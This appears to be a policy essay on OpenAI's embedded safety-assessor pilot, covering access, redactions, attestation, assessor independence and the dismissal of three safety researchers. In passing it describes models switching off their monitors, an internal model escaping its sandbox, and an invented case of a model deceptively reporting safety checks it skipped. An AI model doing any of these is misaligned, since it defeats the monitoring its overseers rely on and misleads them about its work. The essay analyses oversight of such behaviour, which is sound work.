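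Some employees may already be reluctant to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. They wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company's communications about their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal until then. They are hardly neutral, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. But if they are even partly right about this fear, a rule that involves the company before a conversation will deter some of the people most worth hearing from.

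The list would be a limitation even if nobody were afraid. Suppose 400 people at OpenAI work on training and internal deployment, ten of them know about a certain problem, and the approved list has 20 names. If OpenAI drew the names at random, each of the ten would have a 5% chance of being on the list, so the chance that none of them is on it would be about

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

OpenAI will choose people who know the subject, which should give it better odds than a random draw of finding the right people for problems it already understands. It has no way to select for problems it hasn't recognized, so its odds there may be close to those of a random draw.

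Access to Slack would help here, because a search would find the problem if just one of the ten had mentioned it there. Messages also show what people thought before they knew how things would turn out. If the OpenAI team that spotted the agents' message board in May mentioned it on Slack, an assessor could have found the remark without knowing which team to interview.

OpenAI has fair reasons not to open all of Slack to outsiders, since messages there contain legal advice, personal matters and business plans. It could instead open the channels where staff discuss the training run or the monitors under assessment. Employees might then move awkward conversations elsewhere, so it would be best to include messages from before the pilot.

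Von Arx also told NPR that only two of the four assessors "seem to really be allowed to talk to employees", without naming the two. OpenAI's general list includes discussions with researchers and engineers, but OpenAI again says that access depends on what each evaluation needs. Transluce mentions a point of contact at OpenAI for disagreements but doesn't mention interviews. Being unable to talk to employees would be a real handicap in judging evaluations, because the person who wrote a test often knows its weaknesses and may never have written them down.

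A company needs some control over these conversations, because employees may not know which secrets an assessor is cleared to hear, and an engineer in the middle of a training run has limited time to answer questions. But Apollo already can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could therefore let any employee speak to the assessors in confidence without losing control of what reaches the public. It would no longer know who was talking, but that would probably make the assessment better.

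### Appealing a refusal

Transluce has published how it can appeal disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions. It first raises the matter with its point of contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety. If that isn't enough, Transluce can also go to the committee directly.

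Writing directly to the committee is valuable because the point of contact and the executives both work for the company under assessment. An executive who thinks a request is unreasonable might pass it on late or describe it unfavorably. If Transluce can contact the committee directly, nobody at OpenAI has to agree that the dispute is worth the committee's time.

The other three assessors may have the same route, since OpenAI's protocols include oversight and dispute resolution for embedded assessments in general, but only Transluce's is known in this detail. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes mentions an appeal to the committee in the dispute with Apollo, which Meinke raised on social media.

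Transluce also doesn't say whether the committee, after hearing a complaint, can order OpenAI to hand over a model or records, or can only recommend it. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the committee and two other bodies on the grounds that all three hold "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI", but a committee with that responsibility could still depend on executives to carry out what it asks.

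Whether the committee can order access or only advise makes a large difference in practice. Suppose OpenAI's executives refuse to let Transluce see an evaluation because it would reveal how they plan to train the next model. A committee with the power to order access could weigh that secret against the value of the assessment and overrule them. If the committee could only advise, the executives would still decide, though they might well change their minds because it is uncomfortable to ignore one's own board.

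GovAI recommended that embedded assessments have clear escalation mechanisms. Transluce's mechanism is clear about whom to approach and in what order. It would be clearer with a time limit for each answer, written reasons for a refusal, and a statement of whether the committee's decision binds the company. The time limit may be the most urgent for Transluce, because its pilot could end before the committee of board members is able to meet.

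## What may the assessors publish, and who sees the rest?

OpenAI will read an assessor's draft before the public does. Transluce's agreement lets the company receive the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If a draft describes a problem that OpenAI could fix, the company's protocols provide for a responsible disclosure period, which delays publication to allow time for the fix. Transluce will then publish what remains, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted findings. The committee's access comes from Transluce's terms and may not apply to the other assessors.

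This is a considerable change from the old arrangement, in which testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI reviewed their drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which gave it some say over their conclusions. The contract terms were also confidential, according to excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, so a tester who thought the restrictions were unreasonable could not freely describe them.

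### Conclusions and evidence

Apollo's terms give OpenAI more control over the evidence in a report than over its conclusions. In the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo writes that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo signed the agreement and its wording is clear, though some coverage has said the opposite. EconoTimes writes that OpenAI "may remove" confidential information, which is a little stronger than Apollo's "may request".

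It's less clear whether an assessor can refuse a redaction request. Transluce has editorial control over its report and can appeal disagreements about redactions, so it doesn't have to accept every request. But it also warns that redactions could limit its ability to share the full evidence for its claims, which suggests that it can't always refuse.

Suppose Apollo concludes that training rewarded a model for switching off its monitor. The evidence might include the reward code, the name of the task and a few dozen rollouts. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove all of that, but not to change the conclusion. Readers would then have to trust Apollo without seeing the evidence, but this would still be much better than leaving the conclusion out of the report.

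When a finding is precise, it is hard to separate the conclusion from the evidence. "The model switched off its monitor in 12% of long programming tasks" shows how serious the problem is, but it also gives competitors a hint about how OpenAI trains its models. Without the figure and the task, the sentence becomes "the model sometimes switched off its monitor", which a reader might take to mean one case in a thousand. Apollo could instead publish a range, such as 5–20%, which would hide the detail while still showing how serious the problem is.

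The word "simply" is also a weak point, because nearly everything an assessor learns inside OpenAI is confidential, so the company will usually have another reason to redact a finding that embarrasses it. Apollo can at least check whether OpenAI applies that reason consistently. If the company leaves in the failure rates for tasks where a model behaved well, it can't easily argue that the rates for the other tasks are trade secrets.

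### Time to fix a problem

Delaying publication makes most sense for a security hole that an attacker could use. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers its work in general, treats such holes differently from flaws in a model's behavior.

Transluce usually notifies the developer first when it finds a security vulnerability. If the affected system is publicly available, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days before telling the public, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, malicious actors could exploit it, and a specific fix is feasible. A jailbreak that works on almost any request can qualify.

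Deception, manipulation and evaluation awareness normally count as behavioral flaws, and Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of them. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Nobody knows how to remove deception from a model with a quick patch, so keeping a finding of deception secret for two months might protect no one, while publishing it could help customers choose a safer product.

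The policy is only a rough guide to the pilot. Transluce's announcement gives no number of days, and a binding agreement with a developer can override the policy. The 60-day limit also fits embedded work badly because it covers only publicly available systems. If Transluce learned from a safety case how to get past OpenAI's internal monitors, that would be a serious vulnerability, but the limit wouldn't apply to it.

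If the 60 days did apply and Transluce notified OpenAI of a vulnerability on 12 January 2027, its publication could be delayed until 13 March. By then OpenAI might have replaced the model. Transluce could still publish the rest of its report on time and add the vulnerability later.

Assessors may themselves choose to leave some details out of a report. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors. It may also withhold some of the prompts that trigger a flaw, because a developer who has seen all of them could fix the model's responses to those prompts without fixing the underlying problem. Each report would be more useful to readers if it identified the omissions OpenAI had requested.

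### Attestation

To publish anything it learned from employees and can't establish independently, Apollo needs an attestation, a formal statement in which OpenAI confirms it.

This rule is reasonable because an engineer may be repeating a rumor or describing a monitor as it worked six months ago. By attesting to a statement, the company takes responsibility for it, and readers no longer depend on one person's memory.

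An assessor can independently confirm a remark when it concerns something that left a record. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a week in October. Apollo could check the monitor's records. If the monitor normally produces about 50 flags a day but produced none from the 5th to the 11th, Apollo would have good evidence of the outage without relying on the engineer's remark. Apollo also wouldn't have to ask OpenAI about the conversation, which might expose the engineer. OpenAI could still request redactions, because the records are confidential as well.

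The records might not reveal why the monitor stopped. If a manager had switched it off to speed up an experiment and told the team in person, Apollo would probably need an attestation from OpenAI to publish that. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It presumably can't repeat what the engineer said, since that would defeat the rule's purpose.

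A refusal is hard to interpret. OpenAI should decline to attest to something false, but it might also decline because the statement is true and embarrassing. Imagine that Apollo considers an engineer's remark 70% likely to be true, and that OpenAI never attests to false statements. If OpenAI attests to 90% of true statements of this kind, the chance that the remark is true after a refusal is

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3) ≈ 19%.

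The refusal is then strong evidence that the engineer was wrong. If OpenAI attests to only 20% of such statements when they are true, the figure is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 65%,

and the refusal has told Apollo almost nothing. Readers can't know which case they are in unless they know how often OpenAI confirms things that make it look bad. Apollo could help by reporting how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI granted, along with whether any of those granted were unflattering.

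OpenAI's general protocols for embedded assessments include attestation, so the other assessors may have a similar rule. Transluce doesn't mention one in its announcement.

### Results about internal-only models

All the results Transluce makes public will come from released models, because its agreement bars it from publishing any about internal-only ones.

OpenAI's interest in this restriction is understandable, because competitors could learn from test results what an unreleased model can do and roughly how far along it is. But a weak evaluation could do the most damage with the newest internal models, since OpenAI's staff may already rely on them. Suppose an evaluation's grader catches 80% of a released model's deception but only 40% of an internal model's. Transluce could publish the 80% figure but not the 40%, and readers would reasonably conclude that the evaluation was fairly good.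 The report could be accurate even though the evaluation missed most of the deception by the model in use inside the company.

The restriction may also hide bad results more often than good ones. OpenAI is more likely to release a model that does well in testing, and Transluce may then be free to publish what it found. If a model does badly enough, OpenAI may never release it, and the results would stay private.

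A release might not lift the restriction. Under OpenAI's earlier contracts, a model's status depended on whether it was public on the tester's proposed publication date, and unreleased versions and snapshots counted as non-public. If Transluce's agreement works the same way, a January release would lift the restriction on its results for the final model but perhaps not for earlier checkpoints.

OpenAI can publish such results itself, as it did with the internal model that broke out of its sandbox. But if only OpenAI can publish them, it decides which failures the public hears about.

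Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete findings, which should include the results on internal models. Committee members could then question OpenAI's executives about a model before its release, while there is still time to change the plan. Their review would be much less useful as a substitute for public scrutiny, because outside researchers couldn't check the findings and nobody else would know whether the committee had acted on them. Transluce doesn't say whether the committee has to respond.

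Apollo's summary of its disclosure terms contains no such restriction. Apollo would struggle to do its job under one, because it has to report whether models attempted subversion during internal use, and some of those models may be unreleased. OpenAI could still ask it to redact confidential details about them.

### Reading a redacted report

Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its own work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". It describes OpenAI's agreement to this as "an essential part" of the pilot. Apollo has already used the right. Meinke complained about the scope of the assessment in December, when much of the four months remained.

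Readers most need to know whether the assessor saw the evidence missing from a report. A report might conclude, "We found no evidence that training rewarded subversion," and follow this with half a page of redactions. Without an explanation, it could look much the same whether Apollo saw the whole training run or a third of it. If Apollo saw the whole run and OpenAI then removed the examples, the conclusion still rests on all the evidence, and the reader only has to trust Apollo. If Apollo saw a third, the conclusion covers only that third, however trustworthy Apollo is.

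If an unfavorable conclusion survives OpenAI's review of the draft, readers can have some confidence in it even with the examples redacted, because OpenAI has a strong reason to correct mistaken criticism. The review adds less support to a favorable conclusion, since OpenAI has little reason to point out problems the assessor missed.

Apollo and Transluce describe their rights slightly differently. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions. That wording might not cover a redaction that removed every example readers could use to check a claim but left Transluce as confident in it as before.

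Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. OpenAI told NPR that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations. AEF-1 wasn't designed only for embedded work, but if all four assessors used it, readers could at least compare their conditions point by point.

An explanation of a redaction can be too vague to help, partly because it mustn't give away what OpenAI removed. A reader would learn almost nothing from "Some material has been removed" but a lot from "OpenAI removed three failure rates, all higher than the one we report." The second explanation would still reveal very little about OpenAI's technology.

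### One finding under two sets of terms

In an invented case, an assessor is studying an unreleased model that OpenAI's engineers use to maintain a monitor. An engineer remarks that the model sometimes reports running safety checks that it skipped, and that the team gave it more work two weeks after learning this. The assessor reads 400 transcripts and finds such false reports in 12 of them (3%). In all 12, the model's chain of thought shows that it knew the report was false.

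Under Apollo's terms, the transcripts are enough to establish the deception, so Apollo doesn't need an attestation for that. Apollo would also want to know why the model skipped the checks. If the model was trying to weaken the monitor, the finding would refute the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If it was only trying to finish sooner, that would still be evidence of deception, but a less clear case of subversion.

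OpenAI could ask Apollo to redact the transcripts, the description of the monitor, and perhaps the 3% figure. It could also get time to fix the monitor before Apollo published, but it could not ask Apollo to drop the finding merely because it looked bad.

The two weeks are harder to publish. Apollo could look in the monitoring records for a dated flag and some sign that the team had read it. If it found neither, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, a careful reader could still learn a good deal from the public report, which might say that an unreleased model had deceived staff about safety checks, that OpenAI had redacted the examples, and that OpenAI had declined to attest to a statement about its response.

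Under its terms, Transluce can't include the 12 transcripts, the 3% rate or the conclusion that the model was deceptive in its public report, because the model is internal-only. But Transluce is assessing OpenAI's evaluations, so it could test whether they would have caught this behavior. Suppose it gives similar tasks to a released model 400 times. The released model lies about the checks four times, and the grader from OpenAI's deception evaluation misses all four. Transluce could then report a weakness in the evaluation, using the released model as its example. Readers would see a rate of 1% but wouldn't know that a newer model did the same thing three times as often.

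If the released model never lied about the checks, Transluce would have no example to publish. It might still be able to report that none of the evaluations it reviewed tests for this behavior, since that is a fact about the evaluations, not a result about the internal model. OpenAI could ask to redact that statement too, because the evaluations aren't public.

The committee would receive all the findings from the 12 transcripts. Transluce could presumably also pass on the engineer's remark, though its published terms don't cover what employees say. So under those terms the committee might learn about both the deception and the two weeks, while the public learned only that one evaluation had a gap.

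### When the reports are due

None of the four has a firm publication date. The table gives the earliest timing that the published plans support.

| Assessor | Public output | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Report on the six-week pilot | After the pilot ends, around mid-January 2027 |
| Transluce | Any report on the follow-up | After the follow-up, planned for early 2027 |
| Apollo Research | Two reports | No dates known; the four months end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest |
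| Goodfire | Selected findings | As the collaboration progresses |
| METR | No specific report named | No date known |

Apollo's estimate for the end of the pilot is four months after the announcement on 16 November, so a later start would delay it. Apollo could publish its first report sooner, before it finishes the rest of the work. Transluce's first report could come well after January because its staff still have to write it and OpenAI has to review it.

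GovAI recommended that embedded assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Apollo could match that pace with its two reports if the second follows soon after the pilot, and Transluce could if it publishes a report after each round. Goodfire's selected findings probably wouldn't count as detailed reports.

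## How independent are the four assessors of OpenAI?

An assessor can be independent of OpenAI in one respect and dependent on it in another. For example, it may refuse the company's money but need its approval for every person it sends, or choose its own staff but have to answer a question OpenAI wrote. Even an assessor with none of these ties may hope for a job or a contract from OpenAI next year.

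TechCrunch reported on 16 November 2026 that Apollo and Goodfire are paid, while METR and Transluce take no cash but may accept computing resources. The table also lists the other three tests.

| Assessor | Money | Choice of staff | Control of the question | Future interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Receives payment, according to TechCrunch | Unknown | Tests four claims close to its own, but disputes the scope with OpenAI | Further contracts; its own products |
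| Goodfire | Receives payment, according to TechCrunch | Unknown | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | A possible partnership or sale |
| METR | Takes no cash | Unknown | Would set its own priorities within one training run | Continued access to models |
| Transluce | Takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI approves each person | Judges evaluations that OpenAI selects | A follow-up in early 2027 |

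OpenAI has some control over what each of the four assessors tests. In September, before it named any of them, it published the areas it wanted outsiders to assess, as Constantin reported.

### Money

The assessors' own policies support TechCrunch's account of METR and Transluce. Transluce wrote that neither the organization nor its staff would accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot. If the promise didn't include staff, OpenAI could still hire one of the researchers as a consultant. But the promise covers only this pilot, and the two sides haven't finalized the terms of the follow-up. METR has a longer record of refusing money from AI companies while using their models for free.

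Free computing from OpenAI is closer to income when an assessor can spend it on unrelated research, because it replaces money the assessor would otherwise have to raise. But suppose Transluce can use it only to run an evaluation 5,000 times on OpenAI's machines, at $30 per run. OpenAI covers the $150,000, but Transluce can't spend any of it on salaries, so it would be a weak incentive to write a favorable report. The bigger danger is that OpenAI sets a budget too small for the test Transluce wants to run.

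AVERI, another organization that audits AI companies, also accepts free computing but not cash. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives but takes credits for using the models of six companies, including OpenAI.

Being paid doesn't by itself make Apollo's findings untrustworthy. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and somebody has to pay for six researchers to work for four months. How much an assessor would lose by displeasing its client matters more. For example, a hypothetical assessor with a budget of $10 million a year that earns $400,000 from a pilot would have to replace 4% of its budget if it lost the client. If the pilot could grow into a permanent program worth $4 million a year, the assessor would have ten times as much to lose, and that prospect could influence its first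 report more than the pilot fee.

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, Apollo publicly complained that the company had narrowed the work, EconoTimes reported. Apollo's willingness to criticize its client is better evidence of independence than a contract clause would be, although a complaint about access probably hurts OpenAI less than a finding that its models attack their monitors.

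Donations can also bias an assessor. Donors to AI safety research are often already worried about AI, so an assessor that depends on them may find it easier to raise money after an alarming result than after a dull one. But METR's donors, unlike OpenAI, don't decide what METR may see.

Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits on a larger scale. In a simple version, several AI companies would pay into a fund, and an outside body would choose the assessor for each company. OpenAI's money would still help pay for the work, but OpenAI couldn't punish a critical assessor by giving the next contract to someone else. This would work only if the outside body were itself independent of the companies.

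### Choosing the staff

Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI must review and approve the people Transluce sends, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI may not have the same right over the other three teams.

Checks on security and confidentiality are reasonable because the staff will be handling an unreleased model. The check for "conflicts of interest" leaves more room for judgment. Suppose Transluce proposes a researcher who left Anthropic last month, another who left OpenAI after a quarrel with a manager, and a third who has publicly called for a halt to frontier training. OpenAI would have a good case against the researcher from Anthropic and an arguable one against its own former employee. The third researcher has only expressed an opinion, but OpenAI could try to call that a conflict too.

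OpenAI's right to approve staff can affect who joins the team even if OpenAI never rejects anyone, because Transluce has little reason to propose people it expects OpenAI to turn down. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declines. It could also publish, without naming anyone, how many people it proposed, how many OpenAI rejected, and on what grounds.

OpenAI also chose the four organizations, but there is little sign that it picked lenient ones. Mowshowitz, who criticizes the terms of the program, considers all four good choices. METR had published an unflattering investigation of OpenAI's agents less than three months earlier.

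### Conflicts and cooling-off periods

OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessments. A conflict disclosure is a statement to the other party, and perhaps the public, of an interest that could bias someone's judgment. A cooling-off period is a required wait before moving between two conflicting roles. Transluce's summary of its terms mentions no cooling-off period.

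Both details matter because cooling-off periods can serve different purposes. A ban on assessors joining OpenAI would protect the assessment, since a researcher who hopes to work there afterwards has a reason to be agreeable. A rule that covered only moves to competitors such as Anthropic or Google would mainly protect OpenAI's secrets, and would leave that incentive in place.

Such moves are common in this small field. Balesni went from Apollo to OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues. Nick Cammarata moved from OpenAI to Goodfire.

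If a pilot ended in mid-March 2027 and the rule barred assessors' staff from working at OpenAI for six months afterwards, they could start there in mid-September. They might be discussing jobs by the summer, while Apollo was still answering questions about its reports. A two-year ban would be much more effective, but it might put good researchers off joining an assessor. A reasonable compromise would be a ban of about a year and a duty to disclose any job talks as soon as they begin.

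Disclosure should cover grievances as well as hopes. OpenAI dismissed Balesni about six weeks before it announced that it would admit a team from Apollo. Some of Apollo's staff may know him well and think OpenAI treated him badly, which could lead them to judge it more harshly than the evidence warrants. Readers should know about close ties, though it would be silly to exclude everyone with a friend in the dispute.

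### What the assessors might want next

Goodfire has the most obvious commercial interest. The Information reported that OpenAI explored buying the startup for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the reporting, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it declined. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks also covered a possible partnership and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

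The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, since a company that mainly wanted OpenAI's money could have had a lot of it. But Goodfire could still sell later, to OpenAI or someone else, and a successful project on frontier models would probably raise the price.

Goodfire has little reason to hide faults in OpenAI's models, because its debugging tool looks better when it finds bugs. It has more reason to exaggerate how well the tool works. Suppose Goodfire finds a fault, OpenAI changes the training data, and the bad behavior falls by 60%. Goodfire would have a reason to emphasize that drop rather than the bad behavior that remains, or the possibility that an ordinary test would have found the same fault for less money.

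Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, is also one of Goodfire's backers. Bad news about OpenAI's models could therefore please Anthropic and upset OpenAI, which Goodfire hopes to have as a customer. Nobody outside Goodfire knows how strong either pressure is, so outsiders can't assume that the two cancel out.

Apollo Research may have conflicting interests. It promotes a product called Watcher on its website, which also has a section on monitoring. If Apollo wants to sell monitoring to AI companies, it might benefit from finding that OpenAI's monitors miss subversive reasoning. But it would have a reason to write a gentler report if it hopes for more work from OpenAI. Apollo could reduce both concerns by publishing enough about its tests for others to judge the monitors.

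METR and Transluce don't want OpenAI's money but need its cooperation. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to "deepen these relationships over time". Deeper access may be worth more than a fee to an organization that studies frontier models, because no donor can provide it.

METR held back in objecting to redactions during its four-company pilot, which shows that this kind of dependence is real. Transluce may feel the same pressure if it has to criticize OpenAI's evaluations while negotiating broader access to them.

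Dropping an assessor straight after a critical report would damage OpenAI's reputation, because people would notice. Reducing the assessor's access in the next agreement would be much harder to detect, especially if the terms differ in every agreement anyway.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and whether OpenAI's employees feel free to help outside assessors became a public issue. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the newspaper reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

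OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

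The researchers deny wrongdoing, and their accounts differ:

- Tomek Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
- Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
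- Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

These accounts complicate the story of a leak to METR. Korbak says METR was central to his dismissal, but Wang describes a dispute about email, and Balesni's work involved other AI companies. The three also deny being the source for The Information's September 1 article about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

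Both sides could be partly right. Suppose OpenAI's written policy requires approval before anyone sends an internal document to an outsider, but for months the safety team has sent METR documents after only a quick word with a manager. An employee who does the same breaks the policy while following normal practice. The researchers make roughly this complaint in their letter, where they write that conduct the company considered normal a month earlier might now be grounds for dismissal. An outsider would need to see the policy, the messages, and whatever permission the researchers had to judge who is right. OpenAI has fair reasons not to publish an employee's disciplinary record, but it could publish the policy.

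The effect on other employees depends more on what they believe happened than on who is right. If they think the three broke a clear rule, they can follow that rule and keep talking to assessors. But if they think OpenAI punished ordinary cooperation, they are safest saying as little as possible. An engineer who knows of a serious danger might still speak up, but someone with only a vague suspicion, such as that a monitor has flagged unusually little this week, probably won't risk their job over it.

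The case matters especially for employees who deal with assessors every day. Korbak was METR's contact, and under its agreement Transluce first takes disputes to a point of contact at OpenAI. A contact who fears being fired for being too helpful may interpret every unclear rule as strictly as possible. No contract would let the assessor detect this, because each refusal could look like reasonable caution.

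The three researchers also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, naming it one of its four assessors about five weeks after the letter, which is some evidence against the worst interpretation of the dismissals.

OpenAI could reassure its staff with a written rule that employees may discuss the subject of an assessment with the assessors, and that nobody will be disciplined for doing so in good faith. The rule could exclude passwords, personal data and legal advice. It would also make it easier for OpenAI to show that an employee who shared more than it allowed knew the limits.

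### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce's commitment to document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, should make some of these conflicts easier to see.

This promise to describe the conditions is weaker than a promise that they will all meet the standard, but it may be more useful. If Transluce could report only when every condition was satisfactory, readers would learn nothing about a pilot that fell short. Under this promise, it could report, for example, that OpenAI rejected two of its proposed staff or that a limit on computing forced it to drop a test, and readers could take that into account.

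Specific details would help much more than a "yes" beside each condition. An organization that took no fee might truthfully call itself financially independent even if one of its researchers owned OpenAI shares or was discussing a job there. Transluce could state whether any of its embedded staff had such interests, how much computing OpenAI provided, and whether Transluce could use any of it for other work.

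Transluce would still be describing its own independence, and it has an interest in looking independent. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could check some of the facts, since it will receive the full findings and can question both sides. But the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so an outside reviewer, perhaps another evaluator that has no agreement with OpenAI, would be more convincing.

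## Does the pilot deliver the access OpenAI promised?

The pilot falls well short of what Sam Altman promised. In a post on X on 12 September 2026, he said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR. None of the four assessors is known to have it. The pilot probably does satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI signed later that month and which requires much less. Whether OpenAI is giving Apollo even what it announced in November is disputed.

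According to Mowshowitz, Altman made the pledge after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the field, and in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. Leaders of several AI companies were then calling for "pacing the frontier", or controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Apollo Research wrote on 30 September that companies had committed to employee-like access to "their training, evaluation, and deployment", so at least one future assessor understood the promise to cover every stage from training to deployment.

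| Date (2026) | Promise | Main terms | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Altman's post | "Employee-like access" | Which employees the assessors should resemble |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Outside auditors or evaluators assess whether a developer's controls work | Who qualifies, and what counts as independent |
| 16 November | OpenAI's announcement | "Some of the same internal resources our researchers use" | Who decides what an evaluation needs |

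Under Altman's wording, an assessor with employee-like access would start with what the staff can see, and OpenAI would have to justify each exception. Under the announcement, an assessor starts with no access and receives what the evaluation needs. Suppose an assessor reading a rollout finds a mention of an earlier run in which the same trick worked. An OpenAI researcher might open that run's records the same afternoon. The assessor would first have to persuade OpenAI that the evaluation needs the records, which is hard to do before reading them.

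"Employee-like" is vague, but Altman was talking about people who evaluate OpenAI's models, so the fair comparison is with an employee who does that job. OpenAI could instead say that its assessors see more than many of its employees do, and it might be right, since a recruiter presumably can't browse the training data and a researcher may know nothing about a secret project.

### The White House Accord

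*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed the Accord with President Trump. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight among the Accord's requirements, and says it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary, and although it is described as "morally binding", nobody can enforce it in court.

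The commitment to outside assessment is the part of the Accord that matters for the pilot. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may conduct these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the Accord does leave these questions open.

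The commitment is so loose that it is hard to see how OpenAI could fail to meet it. METR and Redwood Research had already spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring, and METR reported the results in October. On a generous reading, that exercise alone was an outside assessment of whether a control worked. The pilot adds three more organizations and much more time. At least in Transluce's case, it also fits the Accord's provision for an independent board committee to oversee findings and responses, because Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee.

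The pilot may fall short on a stricter reading, because it is mostly about models and evaluations, while the Accord is about controls. METR's assessment of the monitors would test OpenAI's controls most directly, but METR and OpenAI have yet to settle its scope. Apollo would also test whether monitors catch subversive reasoning, but it is arguing with OpenAI over how much it can see.

Mowshowitz accepts that the pilot plausibly fulfils the Accord, but he is bothered that OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord and left out Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge, though he hopes it is using the pilot as a step toward fulfilling it.

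### A standard from outside OpenAI

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) describes more exactly what employee-like access could mean. This open letter appeared six days after Altman's post and cites it, along with posts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's "highly privileged employees", by which they meant the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. They said evaluators should be able to use the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as those staff, except where a company has to protect customers' or other outsiders' sensitive data.

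Besides the recruiter, the letter covers independence, publication and retaliation. The table compares the letter's conditions with what is known about the pilot.

| Condition in the letter | The pilot |
|---|---|
| No significant other business with the AI company, and no payment that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment. Apollo and Goodfire receive payment, according to TechCrunch, on terms that aren't public |
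| Several evaluators across a range of important risks | Four organizations, all working on alignment and safeguards |
| Redactions only for a limited time and to protect a few critical interests | Transluce: OpenAI may request redaction of any non-public information. Apollo: OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee if other steps fail. Not stated for the others |
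| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Not stated |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one talks with staff | Transluce: not comparable, by its own account. Apollo: must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff outside an approved list |

Apollo's fee doesn't by itself breach the condition on money, because the letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, not all payment. Goodfire is a harder case because any contract work it is doing to improve OpenAI's models may well count as significant other business.

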